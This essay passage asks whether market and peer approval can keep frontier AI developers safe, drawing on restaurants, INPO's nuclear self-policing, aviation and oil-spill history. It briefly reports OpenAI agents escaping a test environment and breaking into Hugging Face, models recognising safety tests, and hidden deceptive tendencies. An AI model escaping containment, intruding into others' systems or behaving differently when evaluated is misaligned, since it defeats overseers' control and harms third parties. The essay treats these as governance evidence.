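The politics may be changing. Laughlin found that Democrats' net trust in AI brands had fallen to 7.4 by April, while Republicans' remained near 18, and suggested that a Democratic Congress would face more pressure to act against the industry. Democrats then won the November midterms in what Kharazian calls a sweep. SpaceX's shares fell afterwards, but Kharazian attributes the drop to Musk's ties to President Trump, not to anything Grok had done.

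## Where does the comparison with ordinary firms break down?

A restaurant that keeps making people ill will usually lose its customers, which can put it out of business even if they never see the kitchen. The people who get ill find out within a day or so, and they nearly always survive and can warn their friends. They also decide where to eat next, have other restaurants to choose from, and don't need the chef to tell them whether the food was good.

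The formal theory of audiences and codes doesn't depend on all of this, because it explains which organisations last, and a dangerous organisation can last. But people who hope that approval will keep AI safe are assuming that frontier developers resemble restaurants in these five ways. For catastrophic risks, all five resemblances are weak, though there are some arguments for each.

### What five clean years are worth

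Suppose one developer has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 0.1 per cent chance. An investor picks one at random and wants to know whether it is the safer one. She watches it for five years and nothing goes wrong.

The safer developer had a 0.999⁵ chance of such a record, or 99.5 per cent. The more dangerous one had a 0.99⁵ chance, or 95.1 per cent. The probability that she picked the safer one is now

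0.995 / (0.995 + 0.951) ≈ 0.51

After five clean years, her confidence has risen from 50 to 51 per cent. She would need about 243 clean years to reach 90 per cent.

Now suppose that two restaurants have those same odds of making someone ill, 0.1 per cent and 1 per cent, but per meal instead of per year, and that each serves 300 meals a night. The safer one has about a 74 per cent chance of getting through a night without an illness, and the other about 5 per cent. A health inspector who started out thinking she was equally likely to be in either restaurant would be 94 per cent sure after one clean night that she was in the safer one.

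A long clean record can be excellent evidence of safety if failures used to be common, but frontier AI has no earlier failure rate to compare with. *Changing Business as Usual* (National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, 2011) gives the example of the US Navy, which lost about one submarine every three years to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. After the *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard, the Navy began certifying that its submarines could keep water out and recover from flooding. When the commission reported 47 years later, the Navy had lost no certified submarine. At the old rate, the chance of going that long without a loss was less than one in a million.

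The best reply is that audiences can learn from smaller failures. When OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, outsiders learned something about how well OpenAI contained its models, although the incident was far from a catastrophe. If small failures have the same causes as large ones, audiences can use them to judge the risk of a large one without waiting 243 years.

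Minor injuries and major accidents may have different causes, and preventing falls and sprains does little to prevent explosions. In 2009 BP reported that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. During those years, an explosion at its Texas City refinery had killed 15 people, and in 2010 the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 more. Investigators of the refinery explosion found that BP had concentrated on the injury rate while neglecting the hazards of the plant itself.

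In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) expects a similar pattern in AI. Customers notice when a chatbot makes things up, so developers compete to fix that. Work on preventing rare catastrophes gives a developer no reliable competitive advantage, and a start-up that has to show investors rapid growth may feel it can't afford it. Trout works for an AI insurance company and favours compulsory insurance, but this part of the argument doesn't depend on insurance being the answer.

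### When everyone is at risk

A diner who gets food poisoning can stop going to the restaurant, but most of the people who would die in an epidemic that someone designed with AI might never have paid an AI developer anything.

A catastrophe that could harm everyone gives customers, investors and staff a strong reason to care, but each of them can do very little about it. An engineer who cancels her AI subscription gives up a useful tool and lowers the risk of catastrophe by an amount too small to notice. Even if all the engineers would be better off cancelling together, each has a reason to leave it to the others.

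Governments can partly solve this problem by making developers pay for the harm they cause and requiring them to insure against it. An insurer that might have to pay for a disaster has a reason to inspect developers and charge careless ones more. Trout wants the developers to own this insurer jointly, so that each has a financial interest in the others' safety.

However, Trout estimates that commercial insurers can cover at most about $20 billion, and an AI catastrophe could cost far more. Trout also guesses that Sam Altman and Elon Musk wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of a major accident. That guess looks more plausible now than it did in 2025, since Anthropic had $131 billion in cash by the time of its prospectus.

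Trout therefore expects insurance to help more in other ways, such as bringing in people whose job is to think about rare disasters, which overconfident founders tend to neglect. That seems plausible for dangers that somebody has already described, but Trout acknowledges that insurers struggle to price those nobody has thought of.

### A catastrophe with nobody left to judge it

After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in 1989, Congress passed a new law, and Exxon paid around $2.1 billion for the clean-up and rebuilt its safety management system. All of this happened because the people angry with Exxon were still there. Pólos and colleagues similarly recognise a code by how an audience responds to a breach, which assumes that the audience is still there to respond.

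If AI caused human extinction, nobody would be left to sell shares or pass a law. A smaller catastrophe could also weaken the response, for example by disabling a country's courts or financial markets.

The possibility of extinction also makes a clean record harder to interpret. Anyone who checks whether AI has wiped out humanity will find that it hasn't, however high the risk was. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the record as evidence of safety.

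However, audiences can punish dangerous conduct before it causes a disaster. In the 1980s, inspectors reported serious problems at Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, including employees sleeping on the job. The federal regulator ordered the plant to shut down even though there had been no meltdown, and several of the company's top executives eventually lost their jobs. In the theory's terms, the company had broken a code about how to run a reactor.

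An AI developer's audiences could react the same way if it trained a powerful model without containing it properly. But researchers still disagree about which ways of training a model are dangerous, whereas the danger of a reactor operator falling asleep is obvious.

Many of the catastrophes that worry experts, such as attacks on power grids, would leave most governments and courts intact. Only the very worst outcomes would leave no one to judge the developer, though for many people those outcomes are the main reason to worry about AI.

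### A few firms with powerful friends

The studies of survival in other industries covered hundreds of organisations, and more than a thousand in the case of early American carmakers. In a population that large, many bad firms can fail while others learn from the survivors. There are perhaps a dozen frontier developers, and some of them may not be allowed to fail.

Companies take more risks when they expect a government to rescue them, which economists call charity hazard. Trout points out that a government could rescue a developer without a bailout, by paying for the emergency response or by offering cheap loans and contracts to help it recover. Both Democratic and Republican administrations have increasingly treated AI as critical to the economy and national security, and the Justice Department cited national security in arguing to keep xAI's turbines running.

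Developers can't count on this protection, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon called it a supply chain risk. Trout also notes that fears of a government rescue and of a backlash partly conflict, because a government that wants to shut an industry down after a disaster is unlikely to prop it up.

Having more developers would let audiences learn more by trial and error, but it would also raise the chance of a catastrophic mistake that the industry might not survive. Suppose that every developer means well, but each has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that a catastrophic system is safe to release. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them releases such a system is 23 per cent with five developers and 64 per cent with 20. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and his colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

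A small number of firms has one clear advantage, which is that they can keep an eye on one another.

### Audiences that rely on the developers

Outsiders get almost everything they know about the most capable AI models from the developers or from people the developers have given access, whereas a restaurant's customers can taste the food themselves.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* examines what this does to oversight. It compares six arrangements, including software that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, American regulation of AI medical devices, and frontier developers' voluntary commitments. It assesses each on six questions, such as whether outsiders can correct or stop the system, whether the people affected can challenge decisions, and whether the arrangement would survive if one part failed. Medical device regulation did badly on only one question, while the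 voluntary commitments did badly on all six and failed four outright.

The comparison with sentencing software shows why publishing more may not be enough. The company that makes one such tool keeps its method secret, but any competent statistician could check the method if a court forced the company to reveal it. The paper argues that disclosure works less well for frontier AI, for two reasons:

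- Models can recognise safety tests, with close to 80 per cent accuracy in research the paper cites, so more access doesn't guarantee that evaluators will see how a model normally behaves.
- Developers choose the standards, run the tests and interpret the results. Publishing all this shows outsiders how a developer judged itself, but not whether anyone else would agree.

One person made all 36 ratings. The voluntary commitments have both the weakest institutions and the most capable models, and the paper acknowledges that either could explain their poor result. The paper appeared in April 2026, six months before METR's staff began working inside Anthropic.

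Dependence on experts isn't unusual, either. Patients can't check whether a medical device works, but they can rely on a regulator that demands evidence and can order a recall. The paper points out that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding a system's internal workings. But the regulator still has to know when to give the order. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges, but AI tests can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability, even though they can show that it has one.

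Even reviewers with access to a firm can misjudge its safety. About five weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, reviewers surveyed its crew for Transocean, the company that ran the rig. According to the oil spill commission, they judged the rig "relatively strong" in many core aspects of safety management. Yet 46 per cent of the crew members surveyed thought that some of their colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations.

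### Could approval make AI more dangerous?

Audiences might add to the danger as well as fail to notice it. Their approval brings a developer money, staff and permission, all of which it can use to build more powerful models sooner.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them, by Stafford and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of a technology race in which investing in safety can increase risk because it encourages faster deployment of less mature systems. Races between closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous in this model.

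Safety work could increase total risk if the approval it earns leads a developer to release more models. In an invented example, a developer releases one model a year, with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. Its safety work halves the risk of each release to 0.5 per cent. This reassures officials and customers, so the developer now releases three models a year, and its yearly risk rises to about 1.5 per cent. Two releases a year would have kept the yearly risk at about 1 per cent, and one would have halved it. Nobody has measured how much approval speeds up real developers, so this remains only a possibility.

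The usual reply is that somebody will lead the race anyway, and it is better if the leader cares about safety. Anthropic used a version of this argument when it dropped its implied promise to pause. If a careful leader carries a yearly risk of 1 per cent and a careless one 3 per cent, the public gains a lot when the careful one replaces the careless one.

The public is worse off, however, if the careful developer joins the race and the careless one stays in it. The total risk is then about 4 per cent, or higher if the extra competition makes the careless developer hurry. Anthropic's success hasn't removed xAI from the race, and Anthropic's computing deal will send a great deal of money to xAI's parent company. But competitors copied Anthropic's safety framework and can use its published research, so its presence may have made them somewhat safer. The argument for a careful leader depends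 on which of these effects is larger, and no one has good evidence about that.

The leader also may not be the most careful developer. Trout suggests that the company willing to build the most powerful AI the fastest is likely to be the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. This is fairly weak evidence about any particular company, since a developer can also lead because it has more money or better researchers.

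### How nuclear operators came to police one another

The nuclear power industry faced these problems before AI did. Accidents are rare and can harm people who never bought the electricity, there are few operators, governments care a great deal about them, and most people can't judge whether a reactor is safe. Yet American nuclear operators built what many people regard as an unusually effective system for policing themselves.

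The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 turned the public and regulators against the whole nuclear industry. Plant operators realised that a bad accident at any plant could ruin them all, which is where Rees got the title of his book, *Hostages of Each Other*. That December they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. At the time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites. Every two years, a team of about 20 inspectors, some on loan from other operators, spent two weeks at each site. INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose plant had received a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant shutting the plant down.

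The operators also jointly own an insurer that charges less for plants with top grades, and its board would probably withdraw cover from a company that left INPO. INPO's inspectors reported the problems at Peach Bottom, and INPO's harsh criticism helped to bring down the plant's management.

The public never sees the grades, so the operators mostly seek one another's approval. In the theory's terms, their fellow executives are close to an ideal audience because they know how to run a reactor, have read the inspection results, and could lose their own business if another company had an accident. A frontier developer's audiences usually have one or two of these qualities, but rarely all three.

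*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The United States has had no accident comparable to Three Mile Island since 1979. That alone isn't strong evidence that INPO made plants safer, because meltdowns are rare and the government also tightened its rules after the accident. The fall in emergency shutdowns is better evidence, because shutdowns happen often enough to show a trend. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has sometimes criticised INPO for inspecting plants too gently, and has asked whether an industry-funded organisation can be impartial.

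Safety also saves nuclear operators money. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. By contrast, an AI developer whose model has a hidden tendency to deceive people may lose no money until something goes wrong.

### Which of these conditions does AI have?

Aviation is another dangerous industry in which companies work together on safety. Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025), in *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that voluntary bodies have been key to safety in aviation and nuclear power, and that AI companies can learn from them.

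Aviation resembles the restaurant trade much more than nuclear power does. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, so even a small difference in the accident rate eventually shows. Passengers are among those killed in crashes, and they can choose not to fly. Investigators can usually recover the flight recorders. Airlines also learn from mistakes that harm nobody. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own errors confidentially to a NASA-run system, and the regulator generally doesn't penalise them for honest mistakes.

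| Condition | Nuclear power | Aviation | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company's disaster would hurt the others | Yes | To some extent | Probably |
| A major accident has already forced change | Yes | Yes | No, only smaller incidents |
| Experts can count near misses that are relevant to disasters | Yes | Yes | Only partly |
| Designs last long enough for stable standards | Yes | Yes | No |
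| Competitors can share safety information at little cost | Mostly | Mostly | Only some of it |
| A regulator can stop unsafe operations | Yes | Yes | In the EU, but hardly in the US |

AI probably does share the condition that mattered most to the nuclear operators, since most people can't tell the developers apart. Trout thinks one careless company could cause a new "AI winter", a long period in which funding and public trust collapse.

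But a shared danger may not be enough. In 1975 Congress made nuclear operators share the cost of any very large accident, but they didn't set up INPO until after Three Mile Island. AI companies have a joint safety body, the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout thinks it is still very far from resembling INPO. CISAC's *Self-Regulatory Lessons From the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, a summary of a talk by former INPO head James Ellis, describes how industry leaders staffed the institute and ceded significant authority to it. No frontier developer has given its competitors the power to grade its safety or demand an explanation from its chief executive.

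Competition makes that harder. In 1979 most American electricity companies had their own territories and regulated prices, so one operator could help another without losing customers. Frontier developers compete for the same customers, and an inspector on loan from a competitor might learn how to build a better model. Antitrust law also limits what competitors may agree among themselves.

The oil industry had many of the same difficulties. The oil spill commission acknowledged that the industry was more fragmented than nuclear power, its technology was more varied, and its companies had more secrets to protect. The commission still recommended a safety institute modelled on INPO, provided that the industry's lobbying group didn't run it. Airlines compete fiercely on price and still share safety information, which also suggests that competition needn't rule out cooperation.

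Industry self-regulation would be harder without a strong regulator. INPO can be friendly with nuclear operators partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can take away their licences. The oil spill commission describes what can happen without that threat. In 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, started a voluntary programme that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

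Even INPO is having trouble with companies that resemble AI developers. Dozens of firms now want to build new kinds of reactor in the United States, many of them started by Silicon Valley entrepreneurs. Camacho found in April 2026 that only one of the nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors had joined INPO's supplier programme. One reason is that INPO designed its methods for large conventional plants, and many of the newcomers are years from producing electricity. They also haven't seen the benefits of INPO's work, and an industry consultant told Camacho that they are more likely to regard it as red tape. One of the start-ups, Oklo, which Sam Altman supports, said it hoped to join as early as this year.
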